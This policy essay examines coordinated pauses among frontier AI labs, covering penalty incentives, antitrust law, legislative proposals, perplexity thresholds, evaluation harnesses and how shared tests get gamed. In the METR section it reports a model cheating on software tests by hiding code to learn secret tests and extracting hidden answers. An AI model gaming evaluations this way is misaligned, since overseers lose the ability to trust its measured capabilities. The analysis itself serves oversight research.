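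A penalty can solve this problem. Suppose a lab that breaks its promise has a probability *d* of being caught and loses *f* if it is. Pausing becomes the better choice if *df* > 2 − *p*, so an expected penalty of more than 2 is enough however little the labs trust each other. To reach that level, the penalty must be more than 8 if the chance of being caught is one in four, but only more than 2.5 if the chance is four in five. Evaluation makes cooperation possible by letting labs manage with smaller penalties and less trust, so some agreements that would otherwise be too burdensome become worth signing.

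Instead of a fine, the penalty for cheating can be that the other lab goes back to work too. Suppose the values apply to each week of a ten-week pause, and a lab resumes work as soon as it notices the other cheating. Two honest labs get 40 each over the ten weeks. A lab that cheats from the first week and goes unnoticed for three weeks gets 5 in each of those weeks and 2 in each of the other seven, for a total of 29. If it goes unnoticed for seven weeks, it gets 41, which is more than it would have got by being honest. How quickly cheating is noticed therefore matters a good deal. OpenAI broke no agreement when it resumed training in October, but it took three weeks to tell the public.

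A lab that knew the end date of a pause could still restart a week early, before anyone had time to respond. Restarting early becomes riskier if an auditor decides when the pause ends, because the labs don't know which week will be the last. The auditor would also need more than test results, because a capability test of one model can't show whether the lab is training another in a different data centre.

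### The antitrust problem

Alaga and Schuett thought antitrust law could block the whole scheme. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition. A promise between rivals to stop developing products might violate both.

They suggested that labs could make separate commitments without discussing them with each other, and that an auditor could pass on news of a failed test. But a lab that follows these precautions can't ask its rival about its plans, so it has less reason to be two-thirds sure of them.

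US courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output, without considering justifications. Felstead argues that a pausing agreement could fall into this category. Pausing under public pressure carries little antitrust risk, because the labs haven't agreed to anything. A mutual auditor is easier to defend than a direct contract, but one lab's failed test would still keep another lab's product off the market. Notification, verification and penalties would make a pause more effective, but would also help a plaintiff prove that the labs had made an agreement.

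Safety may not be an adequate defence. An association of engineers once argued before the US Supreme Court that price competition would endanger the public, and the Court rejected the argument. Felstead accepts that a court might be more receptive to an argument about catastrophic risk from AI. But a lab's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who don't have to follow federal enforcement policy.

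In a 2024 submission, Anthropic asked regulators to explain which kinds of safety coordination the law allows (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had published guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000, but withdrew them in 2024. In a March 2026 article for Lawfare, Felstead proposed that the two agencies restore and update the guidelines, and signal that they would judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. By June the agencies had opened a public inquiry into the subject, and several respondents had asked them to protect safety work.

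Guidance from federal agencies would reassure the labs somewhat, though it wouldn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution. If the law required labs to stop at a given threshold, they wouldn't need to agree among themselves to do so. In June he saw no sign that Congress was about to pass such a law.

### From a letter to a bill

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the ability to slow down, but they didn't propose a threshold for using it or promise to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like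 labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, followed in September with a three-step plan. Labs would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to employees'; labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress; and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. He conceded that some coordination between labs was "legally challenging" and would need government support. 24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик": Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект* reports that he thought a general slowdown or pause would be the hardest international agreement to achieve.

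The sequel, published on 30 November, is the closest of the recent proposals to a legal duty. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes in detail:

- Labs would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
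- Public agencies, or third parties with a government licence, would test and audit the models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the authorities could block its release, training or internal use.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the labs.
- A lab would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the regulator could extend the wait.
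- Safety and security standards would rise with a model's capabilities, and the authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model that fell short.

In June, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to have a dangerous model's release "blocked or reversed" (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). The November version also covers training and internal use. This matters for coordination because a lab can use an unreleased model to build its successor, and rivals may not know the model exists.

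A regulator with these powers could stop one lab's model without stopping any other lab. Alaga and Schuett's scheme would extend the pause to similar models everywhere. Amodei's waiting period would apply to every lab, whether or not a model failed a test. A lab therefore couldn't avoid the wait by making a model look safe, though it could still try to make the model look less capable than it is. Anthropic is trying out a voluntary 14-day version, which is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants in law.

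Amodei also called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", citing AI's benefits, his belief that people can build it safely, and the danger that authoritarian states would develop it first. Earlier in the year, the Anthropic Institute had said it expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A company can consistently want the option to pause without wanting to pause now, but a rival estimating *p* for Anthropic would have trouble deciding which statement to rely on.

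The details of any bill will matter a great deal. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports an argument by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's policy work, that a leaked draft bill from the company would make it extremely hard for the government to block a model. The draft would also have overridden much state law, whereas Amodei wrote in his November essay that states should remain free to set stricter rules in most areas. Legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans, but Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). They may still face resistance from the White House.

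### Limits agreed between labs

The statement that Altman and Brockman published the same day is closer to a pausing agreement. OpenAI proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, even if researchers align it perfectly. Its reason was that people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Before passing each threshold, a lab would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. For the first threshold, it would have to show that people could still monitor the model. OpenAI suggested using perplexity and other evaluations to set the thresholds.

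Under coordinated pausing, a lab may continue until a test shows danger. OpenAI's proposal shifts the burden of proof to the lab, which must stop at the threshold until it has shown that going further is safe. This would also put the leading lab at a disadvantage, because it would reach each threshold first and have to stop there while its rivals could keep going until they caught up.

Altman and Brockman didn't specify who would judge the safeguards or what would happen to a lab that went ahead anyway. They accepted that the standards would require "some degree of judgment", which is a reason to name the judge early. They also didn't mention antitrust law, though an agreement between competitors to cap their products' capability looks a lot like an agreement to limit output. At present the proposal relies on each lab's willingness to follow it, which won't be enough if carrying on alone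 is worth 5.

### What companies already have to do

The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September have made more specific promises, though the accord is voluntary. At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed that by the end of 2026 each would have its own team and an outside auditor checking the safety of its models, according to CNA (2026). By the same date, they are to announce a process for internal controls that keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. They committed to minimum standards for these controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have an independent committee of each board meet by then to review compliance.

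None of these dates depends on a test result, and the White House didn't say that any finding would oblige a company to pause. In Alaga and Schuett's terms, the accord is still public pressure, though it adds auditors. It could help prepare for a mutual auditor, which would need access and working procedures at several labs, by giving the companies a reason to start arranging both.

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report incidents, as Felstead notes. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. Under Article 92, the office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. Article 93 lets the Commission request that the developer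 take measures to reduce a serious risk, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these powers apply from August 2026.

A developer that ignores such a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion, which may be less than it would gain by staying ahead of its rivals for several months. Losing access to the European market would probably worry the company more. Article 93 doesn't mention halting training, and a request to one developer creates no duty for the others, so the Commission could keep a dangerous model away from European customers without bringing about a coordinated pause.

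### Whether evaluations can do harm

Some people who want governments to stop the development of superintelligence think evaluations make a halt less likely. They argue that a test protects no one unless somebody must act on the result, and that work on tests takes money and talent away from campaigns for binding laws. Outside evaluators also depend on the labs for access, and a lab can present their involvement as evidence that it is responsible, whatever the evaluators find. Their most serious objection is that testing lets labs continue until someone proves that a particular model is dangerous, when the labs should have to prove that it is safe.

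Recent proposals give this objection some support. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that models need testing and auditing but sees no guarantee that either would have "any teeth". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar, who has introduced a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI, responded to Amodei's essay by repeating his call for a ban. A ban would still require evaluations to determine which systems are too capable.

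Defenders of evaluations reply that legislators can more easily require labs to undergo an evaluation that already exists than one that nobody has designed. They compare this with medicines in the United States, where the government had regulated drugs for decades before a 1962 law required manufacturers to prove that a drug worked. By then, institutions existed that could apply the stricter rule.

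The reply is a good defence of developing tests, but a weaker one of adopting a testing regime without consequences and hoping to add them later. The 1962 drug law followed a public disaster, and waiting for one is a poor plan for AI. Barnes also had good reason to want labs to commit early, because once a lab's model has failed a test and customers are waiting, the lab has a strong reason to argue about what the test meant.

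The Institute for Security and Technology found a gap of this kind in a proposed US framework. The framework would require a government body called CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release, but CAISI couldn't block the release. If CAISI didn't finish by a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. A missing result would have the same effect as a pass, so a developer in a hurry would have little reason to help the evaluators finish on time.

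## Choosing a measure that means the same at every lab

Labs that agree to stop at a threshold need to know when each of them has reached it. A lab that only compares its own models can use an imperfect measure as long as it doesn't change it. If the test is too easy or the scoring too harsh, the error affects the old and new models about equally, and staff can still see which is better. Two labs with different tests make different errors, so identical models can get different scores.

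In OpenAI's November 2026 essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes basing shared thresholds partly on perplexity.

### What perplexity measures

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the start of a text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To measure perplexity, a tester runs the model through a text it hasn't seen before and records the probability *p* it gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of *n* tokens,

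perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*).

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

OpenAI published the logarithm of this number, which is the average inside the formula and is also called the loss. The table converts some of OpenAI's figures, assuming they use natural logarithms, as is usual. The last column gives the probability that the model typically assigned to the correct token (strictly, the geometric mean).

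| | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | about 50% |

The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that was kept out of the training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. A rise from 37% to 47% seems small given the difference in ability between the first ChatGPT and a model that does original mathematics. A limit on perplexity would therefore have to be precise to two decimal places.

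### Why OpenAI favours it

Ordinary benchmarks are useful only for models within a limited range of ability. GPT-4 had largely mastered the tests that researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, and most of today's tests would make little sense for GPT-2. Models are not close to a ceiling on perplexity, by contrast. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI had tracked it for years as its main measure of progress in pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. He thinks that pretraining creates most of a model's abilities and that later training and prompting draw them out.

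If he is right, a limit on perplexity could apply before anyone knew which dangerous abilities to test for. It would also cover improvements to pretraining whether a person or a model thought of them, since either kind would lower perplexity. Pachocki thinks AI could produce a rush of such improvements as early as 2027. A limit on computing power would miss many of them. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made this point in a comment quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, arguing that much of the speed-up in AI research comes from using computing power more efficiently.

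Perplexity is also simple to measure. It requires no harness or grading, and refusals can't interfere with the measurement.

Pachocki conceded that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. He wrote that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and that he doesn't know what will appear next. Labs would therefore be choosing a limit without knowing what it protected them from. thezvi also questions how much of the jump in mathematical ability came from better prediction, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports an objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

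He also acknowledged that nobody knows how low the score can go. Some of any text is unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss, which sets a floor. Suppose the floor for log-perplexity on OpenAI's code is 0.60. Going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable loss. If the floor is 0.20, the same step would remove only a seventh. Pachocki expects each small gain to correspond to a larger leap in intelligence as models approach the floor, so evenly spaced limits could allow increasingly large leaps.

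### How the tokenizer changes the score

Perplexity's most important limitation for an agreement between labs is that their scores are hard to compare. One reason is that perplexity is an average per token, and labs use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens.

In an invented example, labs A and B have equally good models, and each model has a total loss of 690 nats (the unit natural logarithms give) on a text of 1,000 bytes. A byte is roughly one character of English. Lab A's tokenizer splits the text into 250 tokens and Lab B's splits it into 200.

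| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 690 nats | 690 nats |
| Tokens | 250 | 200 |
| Loss per token | 2.76 | 3.45 |
| Perplexity | 15.8 | 31.5 |
| Bits per byte | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Lab B's model appears to be twice as uncertain, although it predicted the text just as well. It had fewer tokens to predict, and each covered more text and was harder to guess. The last row removes the effect by dividing the total loss by the length of the text:

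bits per byte = total loss in nats / (ln 2 × number of bytes).

Dividing 690 by ln 2 (about 0.693) gives 995 bits, or about 1.0 bit for each of the 1,000 bytes. The number of tokens no longer appears in the calculation.

A much smaller difference between tokenizers could decide who has to stop. Suppose labs must stop once a model's log-perplexity falls below 0.70, and two equally good models each have a total loss of 6,900 nats on a longer text. A lab whose tokenizer splits the text into 10,000 tokens scores 0.69 and has to stop, while one whose tokenizer produces 9,000 scores about 0.77 and can carry on. Neither lab has done anything wrong, yet the gap between their scores is about as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in OpenAI's figures.

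The problem may affect OpenAI's own chart, because the company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. thezvi mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for this. OpenAI could presumably settle this by checking how it calculated the older scores.

Microsoft has provided the first direct comparison with another lab. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads its AI work, said that its MAI-2 Base model had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. The numbers are comparable because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use its text. Suleyman called that access a special case and suggested that labs might need to report bits per byte instead.

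Other labs have published nothing similar. According to thezvi, Anthropic has said it prefers capability tests but hasn't named one. Diario TI reports, though, that Amodei described OpenAI's measure as a step towards a common measure.

### What bits per byte leaves unsolved

Labs would still have to agree on which text to use. Code is a natural choice for OpenAI, which wanted to share the numbers its researchers rely on most. Pachocki noted that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, because of what OpenAI trained them on. Current models could have a milder version of the same problem. If one lab's model is better at code and another's at biology papers, the choice of text determines which lab reaches the limit first. A limit meant to guard against biological weapons should probably not depend on how well a model predicts code.

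OpenAI's models may also have an advantage on OpenAI's code. The company kept the test sample out of training, but if it trained its models on other parts of the same codebase, they would have learned its naming habits and internal tools. Microsoft's model would then look slightly worse than it is. The sample is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve could be a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

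The text must also be new to every model. Suppose a lab had accidentally included a tenth of it in its training data, and the model had memorised that part so well that its loss there was almost zero. A log-perplexity of 0.76 would fall to about 0.68, in the range where Pachocki expects new abilities to appear. The lab would seem to have made a major advance and might have to stop for no good reason.

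One lab can prevent such accidents by keeping its test text private. A group of labs can't do this as easily, because each has to run the test or trust whoever does, and every copy makes a leak more likely. They could use text written after all of their models had finished training, but they would then need new text for each round. Scores from March and September would not be strictly comparable, since the newer text might be easier to predict.

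The third problem, which better units can't fix, is that perplexity misses gains from reasoning. Modern models often write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which greatly improves their work but, as Pachocki acknowledged, doesn't reduce perplexity. OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. thezvi concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining. If labs had agreed in 2023 to stop at a perplexity slightly below GPT-4's, they might still have been allowed to build GPT-5.2 without extra safeguards.

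The other evaluations OpenAI wants to use alongside perplexity can measure what a finished model does, including what it gains from reasoning, but their scores depend much more on the tester's decisions.

### Three scores for one model

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete in about half of its attempts, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. An agreement could use this measure, for example, by requiring safeguards for any model with a time horizon of more than 24 hours.

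When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than it had in any other public model on the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its early submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways. The last column applies the invented 24-hour limit.

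| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Over 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| As success | More than 270 hours | – | Yes |

A model that steals an answer hasn't done the task, but it might have been able to do it without cheating, so counting every theft as a failure may understate its ability. Counting thefts as successes probably overstates it. Excluding them seems fair, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

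Labs could agree in advance on a rule for scoring cheating. But under METR's usual rule, a model that cheated often would score lower than an equally capable model that didn't, and so would be more likely to stay under the limit, which is an odd result for a safety agreement. Testers would also have to catch the cheating, and METR believes that how often models cheat depends partly on the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks.

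Even a fixed rule would leave doubt here, because the confidence intervals in the first two rows both include 24 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, so the result on a single task changes the success rate in that group by 20 percentage points.

METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It looked instead at other benchmark scores from OpenAI and at the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and judged that the model was not far beyond the best existing models in software and research. It also concluded that the model had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. This was a reasonable way to decide, but a rival would find it hard to write into an agreement.

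### The same model on two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. It isn't a safety evaluation, but few published results show as clearly how much a harness can affect a score. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave the model's best score as 62.7% on one harness and 99.9% on another.

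On the lower-scoring Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that earlier work stays available. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, well above its best result on the Standard harness.

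OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its researchers wrote that they were surprised GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at simple games. They found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When the researchers kept the reasoning and condensed the record, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

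OpenAI recommends testing models with the same settings as its products, because they reflect what customers get. ARC Prize argues that a common, minimal harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and it now plans to publish scores from both setups. For a safety threshold, the higher score is usually the better guide, since people who want to misuse a model will look for settings that work. But a tester who looks for the best settings for each model no longer treats every lab alike, and may need a lab's help to find those settings. OpenAI had a commercial reason to investigate a disappointing score on a puzzle benchmark, but a lab would have much less reason to investigate a reassuringly low score on a test of dangerous abilities.

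Readers can also compare scores that aren't comparable. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW made this mistake too. A government that relied on such reports would have greatly overestimated how much the newer model had improved.

### What happened when governments ran the same tests

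Several countries have set up government institutes to test AI, and in 2024 the institutes formed an international network. The network's joint exercises are useful evidence because the testers had no product to sell and were trying to agree.

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same openly available model, Llama-3.1 405B, so any differences came from the way they ran the tests. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that Singapore scored 89.9% on a set of school mathematics problems, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. All three showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams even used the same examples.

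The institutes shared their code and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to the limit on the model's answer length and to how their software picked out the final answer. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. If a company had published 89.9% in a system card, outsiders would have had no obvious reason to suspect a fault.

On a reading test, the model scored 73.3% in Britain, 77.5% in Singapore and 82.7% in the United States. The American team had asked the model to reason and had spent more time improving its instructions. Debugging couldn't resolve the difference, because no team had made a mistake. To make scores comparable, testers have to agree on how hard to try to get a good score from the model, as well as on the questions.

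*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a second exercise, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third, in July 2025, tested agents and was the largest up to that point. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes cybersecurity tests in which British, Australian and EU teams started from the same settings and then changed them one at a time.

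Doubling the amount of text a model could use on each attempt, from 2.5 million tokens to 5 million, produced almost no extra successes. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, made one model less accurate but hardly affected the other. Requiring every lab to use the same high temperature would therefore have put the first model at a disadvantage. UK AISI suggested finding good settings for each model before the main test, which helps bring out the model's abilities but makes the procedure less uniform.

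The testers also found faults in the computer environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks that the models failed. The tasks were still solvable, but the faults may have lowered the scores. In another part of the exercise, teams used AI models to judge whether agents had behaved safely. The two judge models disagreed with human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time, and were more lenient than the reviewers in most languages. If one lab used human reviewers and another used an AI judge, their safety scores could differ even for the same transcripts.

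These were small studies of older models, and the effects may be larger or smaller in current ones. The network has since written its first guidance on best practice, which covers settings, scoring and elicitation, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). This guidance should remove many accidental differences. The network's first exercise suggests that testers will also need to compare code and transcripts, which government institutes can do much more freely than competing companies.

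### A fixed number or expert judgement

A fixed numerical limit has advantages in an agreement between rival labs. Everyone knows the limit beforehand, and once the labs have agreed on the text, harness and scoring rule, two testers should get nearly the same result. A lab that has crossed the limit can't easily argue that its case is special.

A lab can also aim to stay just within a fixed limit. If the limit were a log-perplexity of 0.70, a lab could stop pretraining at 0.71 and put its remaining effort into reasoning, which perplexity doesn't measure. It would comply with the agreement but might still build the dangerous model the agreement was supposed to prevent. A lab could do this openly, and deliberate gaming would make the problem worse.

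Experts who looked at all the evidence would probably notice. They could take account of the reasoning training, as METR considered other evidence when its own measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol failed. A lab can't easily prepare for an assessment if it doesn't know which facts the experts will consider most important. But rivals can't repeat a judgement the way they can repeat a calculation, and they may suspect that the experts were too friendly to the lab or too afraid of losing access to it. They can partly test this by giving the same evidence to two separate panels and seeing how often the panels disagree, as the institutes did with human and AI judges.

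An agreement could use a number to start a pause and experts to decide when it ends, much as in Alaga and Schuett's scheme. The experts would also need the power to call for a pause when a model is below the limit, or a lab could avoid one by staying at 0.71. That power would bring back some of the uncertainty the number was meant to remove, since a lab could no longer be sure that staying under the limit was enough. This uncertainty is probably worth accepting for the most severe risks, provided the experts have to publish their reasons and rival labs can challenge them.

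## How shared tests are gamed and which signs outsiders miss

Gaming a test means getting a better result without having the property the test is meant to measure. A lab that keeps its model just inside a published limit is obeying the rules, not gaming them. Labs want high scores on coding benchmarks, which help to sell a model, and low scores on tests of dangerous abilities, where a high score could force them to stop. Most of the public evidence of gaming comes from tests on which labs want to score high. The same statistics apply to both kinds of test, but customers soon notice when a model is worse than its score suggests, while few people are in a position to notice when one is more dangerous than its score suggests.

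A lab can game a shared test in five main ways. Each can be deliberate or can develop gradually from ordinary decisions not meant to distort a result.

| Route | How it happens by drift | What an insider notices | What an outsider sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the test or close copies | Data from the web includes the questions and answers | Matches in the training data | A good score, perhaps with worse results on newer questions |
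| Testing many versions and reporting the best | A team uses the test to choose which version to release | The scores of the rejected versions | One score |
| Weak elicitation when a low score is welcome | Testers run out of time, or a tool fails | What the testers tried and what they skipped | A low score and a short account of the method |
| Testing a version or harness unlike the one in use | The product changes after the test | Different settings or version records | The same model name |
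| Leaving out unfavourable tests | A team drops a test it considers faulty | The full list of tests and results | A report with no obvious gap |

### Training on the test

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that labs have widely used to compare models. Each comes from a bug reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the bug report and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check its repair. OpenAI created the set in August 2024 and tracked progress in this kind of work under its Preparedness Framework, so the scores mattered for safety as well as marketing.

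OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on this benchmark. Staff became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks they had considered almost impossible. One task's hidden tests required a setting that wasn't in the problem description. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had introduced the setting and predicted that the hidden tests would check for it.

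For every problem, OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the answers and up to 15 turns to vary its approach, and another model checked that it hadn't given too much away. Each model could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. Given only the identification code for one task, Gemini recited the repair, including the line numbers.

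This is good evidence that all three labs had trained on some of the test, but it doesn't show how much their scores rose as a result. OpenAI found signs that exposure made success more likely but didn't estimate how many points it added. Drift is the most likely explanation, because the projects are public and labs train on public code.

Outsiders with ordinary access to a model can sometimes tell that it has seen a test's answers, as OpenAI did with Claude and Gemini. But a model that can't recite an answer may still have learned from it, and only a lab's staff can search its training data. Outsiders can also compare results on old and new questions. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, cites a check in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from a programming competition and none of ten recent ones.

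Training on close copies of a test can help a model almost as much as training on the test itself. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained models on mixtures containing different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. As the share of arena data rose from zero to 70%, the models' win rate on ArenaHard, a set of similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena, which runs the site, objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to live human voters. The result still shows that a model can improve a great deal on one test without improving much in general.

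In a safety test, the equivalent would be training a model on scenarios like those in the test until it behaved well in them. A lab might do this in good faith, hoping the behaviour would carry over to other situations. Its staff would know which scenarios they had used and could test the model on quite different ones.

### Reporting the best of many versions

Suppose a lab has ten versions of a model, each with a true score of 60. Chance gives each measured score a standard error of 2 points, so about two thirds of measured scores fall within 2 points of the true score. The lab tests all ten versions and publishes the best score. The highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true score, so the lab publishes a score of about 63.

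| Versions tested | Average excess in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 27 | 4.0 points |
| 50 | 4.5 points |

An insider can average all ten scores, which cuts the standard error to about 0.6 points. An outsider who sees only the score of 63 can't tell whether the lab tested a better model once or tested ten ordinary ones. To subtract the 3 points, the outsider would need to know how many versions the lab tested and how noisy the test was.

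Selection works just as well when a lab wants a low score. Suppose a lab must pause if it scores 60 or more on a hacking test, and all ten versions of its model have a true score of 62. If the lab tests one version, the chance of a score below 60 is 16%. If it tests all ten, the chance that at least one scores below 60 is 82%.

The example assumes that the errors in the scores are independent. If every version answers the same questions, they share some of that error, and picking the best score inflates the result less. The versions may also differ in quality, in which case part of the best one's lead is real.

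Chatbot Arena is the best-documented case. Singh and colleagues combined several sources covering two million votes and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that companies could test several versions in private and publish only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

The team also tried it themselves. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four models from other companies or labs in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Some of the team work for Cohere, which competes on the arena, so they had an interest in the outcome.

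LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. LMArena pointed out that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error. It estimated the benefit of private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. On the usual Elo scale, an 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of votes.

LMArena is right that the 17-point gap between the copies was ordinary noise. Each score had a margin of about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11, and two such scores would differ by 12 points on average. But picking the best score can turn ordinary noise into an advantage. With that standard error, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high. LMArena's smaller figure for this advantage implies a standard error of about 5 points, which is plausible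 for a model with more votes. The two sides' evidence is fairly consistent if the advantage is considerable early on and fades later.

The larger claims in *The Leaderboard Illusion* are weaker. In one place it gives a gain of roughly 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another about 50 points from testing 20. Both figures come from a simulation, and LMArena said the researchers had chosen the amount of variation between versions arbitrarily. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, reports another simulation, with identical models, in which the effect was about a tenth as large.

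Under its September 2025 policy, LMArena lets any company test several versions of a model in private, but marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues wanted it to publish every score permanently and limit the number of private versions. Collecting new votes works well against luck, because retesting the chosen version on new questions gives an unbiased score even if the tester doesn't know how many versions the lab rejected. It doesn't help if the lab chose a version that happens to suit the test, because the same sort of voters will favour it again.

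None of this proves Meta cheated. LMArena said its rules allowed the practice and that larger labs enter more models because they develop more. A lab usually finishes training with several candidate models and has to choose one. If it chooses by score on a test, the winner's score on that test will be too high, even if nobody intended it.

### Welcoming a low score

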